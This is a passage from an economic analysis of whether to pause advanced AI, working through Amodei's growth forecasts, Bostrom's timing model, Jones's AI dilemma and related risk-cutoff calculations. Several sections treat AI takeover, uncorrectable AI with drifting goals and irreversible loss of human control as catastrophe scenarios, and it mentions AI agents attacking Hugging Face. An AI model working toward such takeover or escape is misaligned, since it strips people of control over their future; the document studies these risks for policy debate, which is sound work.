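Karpf also points out that Anthropic stands to gain from what its chief executive says, because it is preparing to sell shares to the public and has advertised a potential market of 30 trillion dollars. Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere, but notes that he "is not worried enough to delay going public". Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, also looks for a commercial motive and suggests that an expensive race to build the largest models may be a poor sales pitch. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI*, reports that Amodei has admitted that Anthropic struggles to balance safety with profits.

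The 30 trillion dollar figure also depends on a growth assumption. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Model Puts U.S. GDP at $44.4 Trillion in Extreme AI Scenario* (2026), Anthropic's economic model puts the American economy of 2030 at 34.1 trillion dollars in the modest scenario and 44.4 trillion in the extreme one. The advertised market would equal 88 percent of the first figure or 68 percent of the second. The 30 trillion is a ceiling on possible sales, not a forecast, but it is plausible only if AI can do a large part of the world's paid work, since Patel puts all human wages at roughly 50 trillion dollars a year. An investor who believed the modest scenario would have little reason to take the 30 trillion seriously.

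A motive is a reason to check a forecast, but it does not make the forecast false. The motives here also conflict, because high growth forecasts help to sell shares but weaken the case for pacing. Anyone inventing a number to support Amodei's essays would therefore have picked a lower one. Pacing could suit a company that is already ahead, which is part of Karpf's suspicion, but that suspicion is not evidence about whether OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

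A company's spending may be better evidence of its beliefs than its chief executive's predictions. Patel asked why Anthropic was not buying far more computing power if it expected a country of geniuses so soon. Amodei replied that companies must order data centres a year or two ahead, and that Anthropic would go bankrupt if it committed to a trillion dollars a year of computing and its revenue came to 800 billion. He was confident about the technology but much less sure how quickly revenue would follow. Anthropic's spending therefore reflects more doubt about diffusion than a forecast of 10 to 15 percent growth alone conveys.

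Moll and Imas list motivated reasoning among the possible causes of unrealistic growth forecasts, but their main explanation is that people tend to extrapolate from their immediate surroundings to the whole economy. Amodei's surroundings are unusual. He told Patel that Anthropic's revenue grew from nothing to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025. He said this obviously could not go on forever, and he worried that growth might reach 50 percent in Silicon Valley and places socially connected to it while the rest of the world grew little faster than it does now.

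## Putting a price on a year's delay

Amodei's case for pacing assumes that extra safety is worth the wait. Checking this requires an estimate of the income, health and lives lost because AI's benefits arrive later. A growth rate is enough to calculate the lost income. Estimating the lives lost requires a separate calculation, which depends far more on medicine, and on whose lives count, than on GDP.

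### Lost income

Suppose an economy grows at a rate g0 without advanced AI and would grow at a higher rate g1 with it. If the rise comes d years late, the economy spends d years growing slowly when it could have been growing quickly. Income in every later year is then smaller by the same proportion:

share of later income lost = 1 − ((1 + g0) / (1 + g1))^d

If annual growth is 2 percent before AI and 10 percent after, a one-year delay costs 1 − 1.02/1.10, or about 7 percent of income. A household with an income of $60,000 would have $61,200 a year later instead of $66,000, and it would stay about 7 percent behind for as long as the fast growth lasted.

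The same delay looks much smaller as a matter of timing. The economy still grows by 2 percent during the lost year, and at the faster rate that much growth would have taken only part of a year. At 10 percent it would have taken about 0.2 years, so the economy reaches any given income 0.8 years late. In general:

years late = d × (1 − ln(1 + g0) / ln(1 + g1))

| Yearly growth with AI | Later income lost to a one-year delay | How late any given income arrives | Income of 100 after ten years, without and with the delay |
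|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 percent | 1.4 percent | 0.4 years | 141 and 139 |
| 10 percent | 7 percent | 0.8 years | 259 and 241 |
| 30 percent | 22 percent | 0.9 years | 1,379 and 1,082 |

So with explosive growth, an advocate of racing and a supporter of pausing can both truthfully cite the same model: a year's pause would cost more than a fifth of all later income, and everyone would become just as rich eleven months later than they otherwise would. As growth gets faster, the share of income lost climbs towards 100 percent, but people never reach a given income later by more than the length of the pause.

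The income figure compares two economies on the same date, so it matters to people who have needs on that date, such as a family in debt or a government with pensions to pay. The lateness figure compares the dates on which the two economies reach the same income. It appeals to people who care mainly about where humanity ends up, but it is little comfort to anyone who dies in the meantime. The income figure also has a weakness, which is that it treats losing a fifth of a very large income as no less serious than losing a fifth of today's. In the last row of the table, people who waited are still nearly eleven times richer than when they started. How much the lost income matters to them depends on how quickly extra income becomes less valuable as people get richer, which also determines how much catastrophic risk income growth could justify.

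Both formulas assume that growth stays at 2 percent during the delay. If firms could reach 3.5 percent growth just by using today's AI systems, a one-year pause would cost 6 percent of later income if growth without the pause were 10 percent, and 20 percent if it were 30 percent. If AI could never raise growth above 3.5 percent, the pause would cost nothing. Faster catch-up after a pause would reduce the loss further.

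### Lost lives

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. For anyone who expects AI to cure most diseases, those deaths are a much greater loss from delay than the forgone income. Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) is the most detailed attempt to include them. Bostrom, a philosopher long known for his warnings about human extinction, compares building superintelligence (AI that greatly surpasses people) to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He adopts a person-affecting view, in which only the interests of people who already exist matter. On this view, human extinction is bad because it kills everyone now alive, and the loss of later generations doesn't make it worse.

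His simplest model offers two options, launching superintelligence immediately or never. Without it, the average person has 40 years left to live. With it, medicine lowers everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old and keeps it there, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it lengthens the average life when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 1 − 40/1,400 = 97.1 percent

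This 97 percent is a cutoff risk, the highest probability of catastrophe at which someone would still judge going ahead to be better than not going ahead. The more general version of the rule is

x < 1 − (q0 × m1) / (q1 × m0)

where m0 and m1 are the yearly death rates before and after the launch, and q0 and q1 are the quality of life before and after.

The rule doesn't include GDP. The 40 years and the 1,400 years are both medical inputs. The first is roughly the world's life expectancy at birth, 73 years, minus the median age, a little over 30. The second comes from the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, about 0.07 percent a year. Growth could affect the result only through quality of life, and in the main case that hardly matters. Making life after the launch ten times as good raises the cutoff from 97.1 to 99.7 percent.

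The medical assumption does nearly all the work, as smaller gains in the same formula make clear.

| Remaining life expectancy after the launch | Cutoff risk |
|---|---|
| 41 years | 2.4 percent |
| 45 years | 11 percent |
| 60 years | 33 percent |
| 1,400 years | 97 percent |

Bostrom gives the last two figures himself. With only 20 extra years of life, the quality of those years becomes important, and a tenfold improvement in quality raises the cutoff from 33 to 93 percent. Economic growth forecasts therefore matter more to this argument if AI's medical benefits turn out to be modest.

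The two pictures of growth correspond only loosely to the rows of the table. A cheap pill that prevented a million deaths would add very little to GDP, so AI could in principle save many lives while growth stayed low. But the 1,400-year case depends on an AI that can cure every major disease and reverse ageing. Such an AI could presumably do most other research too, so the case is much closer to the explosive picture. Someone who expects 3.5 percent growth because they think AI will be a useful assistant therefore should not use the 97 percent figure.

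### Waiting for a safer launch

The world could also delay AI temporarily, so Bostrom's next model assumes that safety research reduces the risk during the wait. The figures below are the waiting times that give existing people the longest average lives.

| Risk if launched now | Risk falls by 1 percent a year | By 10 percent | By 50 percent | By 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | No wait | No wait | 7 months | 8 months |
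| 20 percent | No wait | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50 percent | No wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80 percent | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

These are proportional reductions, so a risk of 20 percent that falls by 10 percent a year stands at 18 percent after one year. The table's results come from comparing this gain of 2 percentage points with the lives lost by waiting. During that year 2.5 percent of people die, and an immediate launch, with its 80 percent chance of success, would have saved four fifths of them, or 2 percent of the population. The gain and loss are almost equal, so the best wait is short. If the risk starts at 50 percent, the first year removes 5 points and loses only 1.25 percent of the population, so waiting remains worthwhile until the risk has fallen to about 19 percent. Waiting is pointless if safety research is very slow,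 because the risk barely falls, while a short wait is enough if research is very fast.

However, the death rate in this model is too high for the near future. Bostrom assumes a constant rate that leaves people an average of 40 more years to live, which works out to 2.5 percent a year, or about 200 million deaths in the first year of a delay. The true figure is 62 million, about 0.8 percent of the world's population, because most people alive today are young or middle-aged and will die decades from now. Using 0.8 percent in the same rule, without changing any assumption about AI, lengthens the wait in the example from eight months to roughly ten years and lowers the risk at launch from 19 percent to 6 or 7 percent. Bostrom does advise readers not to fixate on his numbers.

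Other refinements can lengthen or shorten the best wait. If people value each future year 3 percent less than the year before, the eight-month wait becomes 2.6 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, there is no reason to wait. If extra years of life lose some of their value as lives get longer, the best wait is 1.1 years.

Bostrom bases his practical advice on another version of the model, in which the speed of safety research changes over time. Before a dangerous system exists, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once they have the system itself, they can test it and use its abilities in their own work, so progress should be fast until the easier problems run out. In one scenario, the risk falls at an annual rate of 70 percent for 3.6 months, 25 percent for the next year, 5 percent for five years and 2 percent after that. The best pause then lasts 3.6 months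 if the risk starts at 5 percent, 1.3 years if it starts at 20 or 50 percent, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80 percent. It can even be worth hurrying to reach the productive period sooner. Bostrom's advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is that developers should move quickly to the capability and then pause briefly before putting it into full use.

The best pauses in that scenario end exactly when Bostrom assumes that safety research will slow down. The advice to keep a pause brief therefore depends largely on his forecast that the most useful safety work will be over in about 16 months. The advice to pause late is better supported, and Amodei gave a similar reason for not slowing down in 2023. But Amodei wants to slow down now, and Bostrom's pause begins only when the full capability is available.

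In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) treats the speed of safety research as the main uncertainty. Gan models an AI company that divides its computing power between serving customers, safety research and making its models more capable, and measures the loss from delay by the services customers go without. In the main scenario, full-speed development has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, a figure from the forecasters of the AI Futures Project. The company can instead do safety research first and then develop its models up to a year later than it otherwise would have. If safety research is only just productive enough to meet the model's safety limit and deadline, this lowers the risk to 8 percent, and customers lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years, including all the value from the first two years. If safety research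 is as productive as the scenario's best estimate, the plan of this kind with the least loss to customers starts with 7.5 months of safety research, and they lose 4.1 percent.

Gan does not convert catastrophe into money or lives, so readers have to weigh the two figures themselves. Most people will not find that hard in this scenario, because a reduction in risk of 67 percentage points is large compared with a loss of 13 percent of one industry's output. A pause looks worse if the starting risk is low or safety research achieves little.

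### Counting future people

Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" (2003) reaches a very different conclusion. It argues that cutting existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its potential, by one percentage point outweighs a delay of more than 10 million years. On the paper's conservative estimate, each second of delay in spreading through the local supercluster of galaxies forgoes more than ten trillion lives, which seems a strong reason to hurry. Reducing the risk matters more because the galaxies will last for billions of years. If a good future would last at least a billion years, a one-point increase in the chance of reaching it is worth at least 1 percent of a billion years, or 10 million years.

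By the same arithmetic, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers existential risk by a ten-millionth of a percentage point. In the 2026 timing model, with a starting risk of 20 percent, the delay has to lower the risk by about 2 percentage points. The second threshold is 20 million times the first, and neither calculation uses a growth rate. The thresholds differ because the earlier argument includes everyone who might ever live, while the 2026 model includes only people alive today.

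Bostrom had already noted in 2003 that someone who cared only about existing people, and thought those people might live to enjoy advanced technology, would have to balance the danger of extinction against the danger of their dying of old age first. The 2026 paper uses models to carry out that calculation, so it is not exactly a change of mind. It leaves the effect on future generations for later work.

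Many people presumably hold a view somewhere between the two. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader rebuilt the timing model on the assumption that people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for all future generations. With an initial risk of 20 percent that falls by a tenth each year, the best launch date moved from 8 months away to 11 years away. The longer wait lowered existing people's life expectancy from 1,120 years to 1,008 and the risk at launch from 19 percent to about 6 percent. A fairly small concern for future generations is enough to turn the case for a short pause into a case for a long one.

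### Objections and Bostrom's replies

Another reader in that discussion pointed to a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk can also represent the expected share of humanity that a launch would kill. If so, the simple model would justify killing 97 percent of people for certain so that the other 3 percent could live for 1,400 years. That averages 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years per person, which is more than 40. Most people would find this plan monstrous, but to someone who cares at all about the future, it is better than the original model's gamble, because the survivors could have children and rebuild, whereas a failed launch would leave nobody.

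Bostrom replied that the model shows only that launching would raise life expectancy at risks of up to 97 percent, not that such a risk is acceptable. The model leaves out fairness and the declining value of extra years. He added that killing people at random may differ morally from allowing technology to advance, even when the numbers match. A lottery that gives everyone the same chance also produces very unequal results, and some people object to that inequality in itself.

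These replies are fair but incomplete, and they limit how the 97 percent figure can be used. It describes averages, so using it to defend a launch requires a further moral argument that Bostrom does not supply. The reader answered that the later models have the same problem at lower levels of risk. With a starting risk of 50 percent that falls by 5 percent a year, the best time to launch under the timing model is while the risk is still 32 percent, although a few more decades of safety work would bring it close to zero. Bostrom's appeal to the declining value of extra years reduces this problem but does not remove it.

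The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects to Bostrom's whole approach. He argues that Bostrom ignores both future people and what existing people want. He thinks most people would not accept even a 1 percent chance of being killed by AI in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. Häggström also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to approve before anyone takes such a step.

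Bostrom answered similar complaints from other readers. He does not claim that the person-affecting view is correct. He thinks it is worth examining separately as one part of a more plausible mixed view. He argued that governments behave more as if they serve their current citizens than all possible future people. He also argued that although a patient makes the final decision about surgery, someone else can still work out the odds to help the patient choose.

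The last answer works for a real operation, because a patient who refuses isn't operated on. A launch would affect billions of people whether or not they agreed to it, so the comparison with surgery fails on consent. A price for delay can help voters decide but cannot replace their decision.

Häggström calls Bostrom's restriction to existing people a "deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom disown the conclusion if anyone acts on it. That seems too harsh. The abstract states the restriction in its second sentence, and the economics blog Marginal Revolution included that sentence in its post on the paper, *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026). Bostrom also writes that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Still, the surgery comparison is much easier to remember, and a policymaker could easily repeat it without the restriction.

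### How a price goes wrong

The most common mistake is to treat delaying AI as never building it. When Bostrom writes that if nobody builds superintelligence, everyone dies, he is describing a world that never builds it. Building it a year later would mean a year's worth of preventable deaths, at most about 62 million. That is a terrible number, but it is less than 1 percent of the people now alive. The same mistake exaggerates the lost income. If AI brought 30 percent annual growth, an economy that never got it would be 91 percent poorer after ten years than one that got it on time, while an economy that got it a year late would be 22 percent poorer.

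Even the 22 percent lasts only as long as the boom. Suppose AI raises growth to 10 percent for ten years, after which bottlenecks return it to 2 percent. An economy that starts the boom a year late is poorer for ten years, but from the eleventh year on it is exactly as rich as it would have been without the delay. The total loss over the decade is about 1.3 times today's yearly income. If AI raises growth to only 3.5 percent, the loss is less than a fifth of one year's income.

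A temporary pause could become permanent, which Bostrom lists among the ways a pause might backfire. Opponents of pausing who fear this should give it a probability. With 30 percent growth, a one-in-ten chance that a one-year pause never ends raises the expected loss of income after ten years from 22 to about 28 percent. That increase is significant, but the expected loss is still far below the 91 percent loss from a permanent pause.

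Estimates of the lives lost to delay are also too high if they assume that medicine won't improve without advanced AI. In Bostrom's example, if deaths from ageing were about to fall by 90 percent within five years for some other reason, fewer people would die during a 50-year wait for superintelligence than during a 10-year wait at today's death rates. He also recalculates his scenarios for a world in which death rates have already collapsed by the time the system is ready. For a starting risk of 50 percent, the best pause in the scenario described above grows from 1.3 to 6.3 years.

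But he never estimates how likely such progress is, as several readers pointed out. He replied that longevity research has so far been slow, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. That possibility weakens the case for hurrying, because existing systems could work on medicine during a pause. A careful estimate of the harm from delay would count only the deaths that the delayed system would prevent and existing tools would not. If those were 1 percent of all deaths, a year's delay would lead to about 620,000 deaths instead of 62 million.

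An average also doesn't show who gains. Bostrom points out that old, sick and poor people have the most reason to want an early launch, since they have less to lose and cannot wait as long, and argues that giving extra weight to the worst off strengthens the case for speed. His argument depends on the treatments reaching them. If only a tenth of people ever got the 1,400 years and everyone else kept their 40, average life expectancy would be 176 years and the cutoff risk would still be 77 percent. At that cutoff, nine people in ten would face a 77 percent chance of death and gain no extra years.

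The same problem arises with income. Amodei worries about 50 percent growth in Silicon Valley and ordinary growth elsewhere. In that case, a year's delay would cost a few million people about a third of their later income and everyone else very little.

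## Deciding how much catastrophic risk growth can justify

A decade of 30 percent annual growth would make people nearly fourteen times richer. Whether that is worth a chance of everyone dying depends on how much better life becomes as income rises. That question matters little in Bostrom's timing model because the model counts years of life. Charles Jones's working paper *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) includes both income and survival in one calculation. It appeared a year later in *American Economic Review: Insights* as *The AI Dilemma*.

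### What extra income is worth

Economists measure how well off a person is by utility, a number that rises with consumption, which is what the person spends on goods and services in a year. Utility rises more slowly as consumption grows, because an extra $1,000 matters less to a rich person than to a poor one. The curvature of utility measures how fast extra money loses value. At curvature 1, called logarithmic utility, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. At curvature 2, the extra dollar is worth a quarter as much, and each doubling adds half as much utility as the one before. These shrinking additions have a finite sum, so utility stays below a certain ceiling however much money a person has.

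Weighing income against death also requires a value for being alive. Jones sets the utility of being dead at zero and values a statistical life at $10 million, a common American estimate. At that value, for example, 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying. A 40-year-old might live another 40 years, so $10 million comes to $250,000 for each year of life. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years' consumption.

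If c is consumption as a multiple of today's average, the formulas that fit this value are:

- logarithmic utility: u = 6 + ln(c)
- curvature 2: u = 7 − 1/c

| Consumption compared with today | Utility at curvature 1 | At curvature 1.5 | At curvature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 times | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| 10 times | 8.3 | 7.4 | 6.9 |
| 55 times | 10 | 7.7 | 6.98 |
| Unlimited | No limit | 8 | 7 |

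At curvature 2, unlimited wealth makes life only a sixth better than an average American's life today, and doubling consumption provides half of that improvement.

### How long to run a risky technology

In Jones's first model, society can switch on an AI that raises consumption by 10 percent a year but might kill everyone in any year that it runs. People choose in advance how long to run it, and consumption stops growing when they switch it off. Another year is worthwhile as long as

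yearly risk × value of a year of life < yearly growth

If a year of life is worth six years' consumption, a 1 percent yearly risk of catastrophe has an expected loss of 0.01 × 6 = 6 percent of consumption. The gain from AI is 10 percent of consumption, so people switch it on. As they get richer they have more to lose, and they stop when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

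Under logarithmic utility, the value of a year of life is 6 + ln(c), which reaches 10 only after 40 years, when consumption has grown 55-fold. The cumulative risk by then is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33 percent. At curvature 2, the value is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is 57 percent higher, so people stop after 4.5 years and accept a 4 percent risk. At curvature 3, they stop after 2.4 years and accept a 2 percent risk. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, the expected loss of 12 percent exceeds the gain, and nobody switches the AI on at any of these curvatures.

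Jones calls the yearly risks of 1 and 2 percent "completely made up", but the rule is easy to apply to other growth rates. At a yearly risk of 1 percent, growth of 3.5 percent never justifies starting, because it is below the threshold of 6 percent. Growth of 30 percent justifies running the AI for 80 years under logarithmic utility, with a total risk of 55 percent, but for only 5 years at curvature 2, with a total risk of 5 percent. Whether to start therefore depends on the growth rate at every curvature. At curvature 2, however, tripling growth from 10 to 30 percent barely changes how much risk people accept.

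### Calculating the cutoff risk

Jones's second model is closer to the decision that people argue about. Society takes a single gamble when it launches the AI, and survivors enjoy permanently faster growth. The example below is a simplified version with a constant population. The arithmetic is not Jones's, but it gives practically the same answers where the two overlap.

Suppose a year of life is worth six years' consumption, consumption grows by 2 percent a year without AI, and each future year counts 2 percent less than the year before. This last figure is the discount rate. The steps under logarithmic utility are:

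1. Add up the discounted utility of all future years. If consumption grows at rate g, the total is 6/0.02 + g/0.02², or 300 + 2,500g.
2. Without AI, g is 0.02 and the total is 350.
3. With AI and 10 percent growth, g is 0.10 and the total is 550.
4. If the launch kills everyone with probability p, its expected value is (1 − p) × 550. That exceeds 350 as long as p is below 1 − 350/550, so the cutoff risk is 36 percent.

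At curvature 2, the total in the first step is 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + g). This equals 325 without AI and 341.7 with 10 percent growth, so the cutoff risk is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9 percent. The same steps give the rest of the table.

| Yearly growth with AI | Cutoff risk at curvature 1 | At curvature 1.5 | At curvature 2 | At curvature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 percent | 10 percent | 4 percent | 2 percent | 0.9 percent |
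| 10 percent | 36 percent | 10 percent | 5 percent | 1.9 percent |
| 30 percent | 67 percent | 14 percent | 6 percent | 2.3 percent |
| Unlimited | 100 percent | 17 percent | 7 percent | 2.6 percent |

Under logarithmic utility, the growth assumption determines how much risk is acceptable. A 20 percent risk of extinction is far too high if AI brings 3.5 percent growth but easily acceptable if it brings 10 percent. When the curvature of utility is 2, a 20 percent risk is unacceptable however fast the economy grows, and expecting 30 percent growth instead of 10 percent barely changes how much risk is acceptable. Anyone who defends a large gamble by pointing to explosive growth is therefore also assuming that extra money keeps most of its value as people become extremely rich.

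The last row shows Jones's singularity case, in which AI immediately makes consumption infinite. Under logarithmic utility, any risk short of certain extinction would be worth taking, a conclusion Jones finds unappealing. At curvature 2, even infinite consumption justifies a risk of only 7 percent.

Jones, too, expects the largest benefits and the largest dangers to come together. Someone who raises their growth assumption from 3.5 to 30 percent therefore gets a higher cutoff for acceptable risk but probably also faces a higher risk, so the case for launching could weaken.

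The high cutoffs under logarithmic utility also require fast growth to last forever. A century of 30 percent growth would multiply consumption by more than a hundred billion. If fast growth lasts only ten years and then returns to 2 percent, the logarithmic cutoffs fall to about 2 percent for growth of 3.5 percent, 9 percent for growth of 10 percent and 27 percent for growth of 30 percent. At curvature 2, the corresponding cutoffs are about 1, 3 and 6 percent. The last of these is almost the same as under permanent growth, because ten years of 30 percent growth already bring people most of the way to the upper limit on utility.

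A cutoff also applies to only one decision. If AI developers made ten launches, each with a 5 percent chance of killing everyone, the total risk would be about 40 percent.

### Choosing a curvature

Jones notes that much economic research uses curvatures above 1, and Growiec and Prettner treat 1.5 as empirically reasonable in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2026). Estimates like these come from ordinary choices about work, saving and financial risk. Nobody has observed how people value a 55-fold rise in consumption, so applying any curvature to a rise that large is a big extrapolation.

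The ceiling on utility may also be too low. Houlden (2024) relays this objection from the economist Philip Trammell in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, a post for the effective altruism community. A thousand years ago, no amount of money could buy modern medicines or electronics. If growth consists largely of new products, the best life that money can buy keeps improving, so a formula with a fixed ceiling undervalues growth.

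Curvature 2 also gives strange results for poor people. The formula 7 − 1/c falls to zero at a seventh of average American consumption, about $5,700 a year, which implies that living on less is worse than being dead. Billions of people live on less and plainly don't consider their lives worse than death. Even at curvature 1.5, the threshold is $2,500. The curved formulas may describe rich people's gains reasonably well, but they are an unreliable measure of what the world's poor could lose.

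Jones expects people on low incomes to accept more risk because extra money is worth more to them, so a single cutoff for humanity hides differences between people. At curvature 2 and 10 percent growth, the cutoff in the worked example is 5 percent for an average American, 10 percent for someone with half that consumption and 21 percent for someone with a quarter of it, if the growth reaches them.

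The people who make the decision may not have typical preferences either. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), Jones warns that AI entrepreneurs may tolerate more risk than the average person. Growiec and Prettner suspect the same of AI company leaders and add that competition could push them to gamble.

Another objection is that utility in these models depends only on consumption. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that such an objective leaves much of what makes a life good unspecified. If people stayed alive and rich but permanently lost control of their future to AI, Jones's calculation would count that as a complete success.

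### Growiec and Prettner's scenarios

Growiec and Prettner do treat permanent disempowerment as a catastrophe. They consider an AI able to do every economically valuable task better than people, and multiply probabilities along two paths to disaster:

probability of disaster = p1 × p2 × p3 + p1 × p2 × (1 − p3) × p4

Here p1 is the probability that such an AI arrives, p2 that it takes over the main decisions, and p3 that its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start. The last term, p4, is the probability that an AI with good initial goals later goes wrong and cannot be corrected. If p1 and p2 were both 100 percent and p3 and p4 were both 10 percent, the probability of disaster would be 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19 percent.

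Growiec and Prettner then ask how much risk a planner acting for everyone would accept. Their baseline assumes growth of 30 percent with AI and 1.75 percent without it, a discount rate of 3 percent and a utility curvature of 1.5. In this baseline, the planner would accept at most a 0.28 percent chance of immediate extinction. If extinction were certain but delayed, the planner would accept the AI only if humanity had at least 196 years left. With logarithmic utility and the same growth and discount rates, the highest acceptable chance of immediate extinction rises to 45 percent, and the minimum delay before certain extinction falls to 42 years. If the danger keeps rising as people consume more, the planner in the baseline never accepts the AI.

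The 0.28 percent cutoff is far below the 14 percent in the table above for the same curvature and growth rate, mainly because Growiec and Prettner's formula places a much higher value on life. In the formula, utility is zero when consumption is 1, and their results imply a starting consumption of about 47,000. That looks like a yearly amount in dollars, in which case life is worth living on anything over a dollar a year. At curvature 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years' consumption, or some $20 million, compared with Jones's $250,000. Using Jones's value in their baseline raises the cutoff from 0.28 to about 16 percent.

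A reader who thinks American estimates undervalue life can defend a cutoff below 16 percent, but a cutoff of 0.28 percent requires a value of life about seventy times higher. The results do support the conclusion that growth matters little once utility has a ceiling. In the model, at curvature 1.5 and a 3 percent discount rate, raising growth from 10 percent to 40 percent raises the cutoff from 0.18 percent to 0.30 percent.

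Growiec and Prettner also assume that explosive growth requires an AI takeover, because human decision-makers would slow everything down. In Epoch AI's GATE model, however, growth becomes very fast long before AI has automated every task, which suggests that a takeover isn't necessary. If people could have rapid growth while keeping control, they should compare the gamble with that option instead of with 2 percent growth. If the economy in the worked example could grow at 10 percent without a takeover and 30 percent with one, the cutoff for accepting the takeover would fall from 67 percent to 48 percent under logarithmic utility. At curvature 2, it would be only 1.5 percent.

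### Longer lives and future generations

Medical progress changes Jones's results much more than faster growth does. Half of the 2 percent discount rate in his second model is the yearly chance of dying. If AI halves that chance, life expectancy doubles from 100 to 200 years. With 10 percent growth, the cutoff then rises from 4.9 to 29 percent at curvature 2, and from 1.9 to 26.5 percent at curvature 3. In the model, extra years of life don't lose value the way extra money does, so they can offset the risk of extinction directly.

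Almost none of this increase comes from faster growth. In the worked example at curvature 2, halving the death rate gives a cutoff of 26 percent even if growth stays at 2 percent. Raising growth to 30 percent adds only 4 points. Someone who expects AI to double human lifespans can therefore accept a large risk even if they expect growth to stay low. However, AI that could double lifespans would probably also speed up growth, as would AI that could produce Bostrom's much longer lifespans.

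Giving more weight to future generations means using a lower discount rate. At curvature 2, lowering the rate from 2 to 1 percent reduces the cutoff for unlimited growth from 7.1 to 4.8 percent, and a rate of 0.1 percent reduces it to 0.7 percent. Ordinary growth of 2 percent would eventually bring later generations close to the ceiling on utility anyway, so they would gain little from an early singularity but lose everything in an extinction. Logarithmic utility has no ceiling, and a lower discount rate raises the cutoff instead. With 10 percent growth, the cutoff rises from 36 to 50 percent when the discount rate falls from 2 to 1 percent, because the gap between this economy and one with ordinary growth keeps widening.

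*The Paradox of Doom* (2025) shows how much the discount rate depends on whose welfare one counts. An individual's rate is roughly the yearly risk of death plus that of human extinction. Society's rate is the same sum minus the birth rate, because new people replace those who die. If deaths and births are both 1 percent a year and the extinction risk is 0.1 percent, the individual's rate is 1.1 percent and society's is 0.1 percent. At curvature 2, the corresponding cutoffs for unlimited growth are 5.1 and 0.7 percent.

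Jones finds an exception when AI also halves the death rate. If the future counts almost as much as the present, the cutoff at curvature 2 rises to 91 percent, because every later generation lives longer and more people are alive at any time. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births, doubling life expectancy eventually doubles the population, so someone who adds up everyone's welfare without discounting would accept a 50 percent risk.

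This seems to contradict Bostrom's earlier argument that tiny reductions in extinction risk justify enormous delays. The conclusions differ because people in Jones's model never get the longer lives if they refuse the gamble. If ordinary medicine would halve the death rate a century later, someone who cared equally about every century would have little reason to risk extinction to get that gain sooner.

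### Lowering the risk before taking it

The cutoffs discussed so far apply to a choice between launching now and never launching. Jones acknowledges that it may be better to wait while safety research lowers the risk, and that his calculations apply once the risk can't fall any further.

Houlden starts by changing Jones's first model so that the economy grows by 2 percent a year when the AI is off. Running the AI for another year then adds 8 percentage points of growth instead of 10, and extinction would destroy a better future. With utility close to logarithmic and a yearly risk of 1 percent, the best time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15.

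Houlden then considers a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk from 1 percent to 0.95 or 0.9 percent, before the arrival of AI that brings 30 percent growth. The pause has a reported gain, of up to 3.27 percent of the value of the future, only when curvature is low and either the discount rate is low or the larger reduction in risk applies. In the other cases it makes people worse off. In the original version of a further calculation, where people could choose the length of the pause, few cases justified one.

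In August 2025, Houlden reported an error in the code for the last calculation, which had searched for the best pause only among nearby options. The corrected code finds worthwhile pauses in more cases. The six-month result at higher curvatures also looks doubtful. Reworking it at curvature 2 with a 2 percent discount rate suggests that waiting loses about 0.05 percent of the value of the future, while cutting the risk by a tenth gains more than 0.2 percent.

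The worked example gives a similar answer. Suppose a launch today would carry a 4 percent risk, and a year's wait would expose nobody to extra danger. The wait is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by at least this much:

| Yearly growth with AI | Logarithmic utility | Curvature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 0.7 points | 0.12 points |
| 30 percent | 1.3 points | 0.17 points |

Faster growth increases the loss from waiting, as it did when the loss was measured in income. But at curvature 2, the reduction in catastrophic risk needed to justify a year's delay is so small that even slow safety research could achieve it.

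Waiting can also be dangerous. Gan separates state hazard, which builds up with time spent at a given capability level, from step hazard, which comes from each advance to a higher level. A pause prevents further step hazard, but systems already in use still create state hazard. If state hazard is large, a long pause could cancel much of the safety it was meant to provide.

In Gan's main scenario, full-speed development carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe, which exceeds every cutoff in the worked example's main table except the one for unlimited growth under logarithmic utility. Doing safety research first lowers the risk to 8 percent. That is low enough to accept under logarithmic utility at all three test rates for growth with AI, but too high at curvature 2, even for infinite consumption. Gan's catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control, so this comparison assumes that such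 a loss is as bad as extinction.

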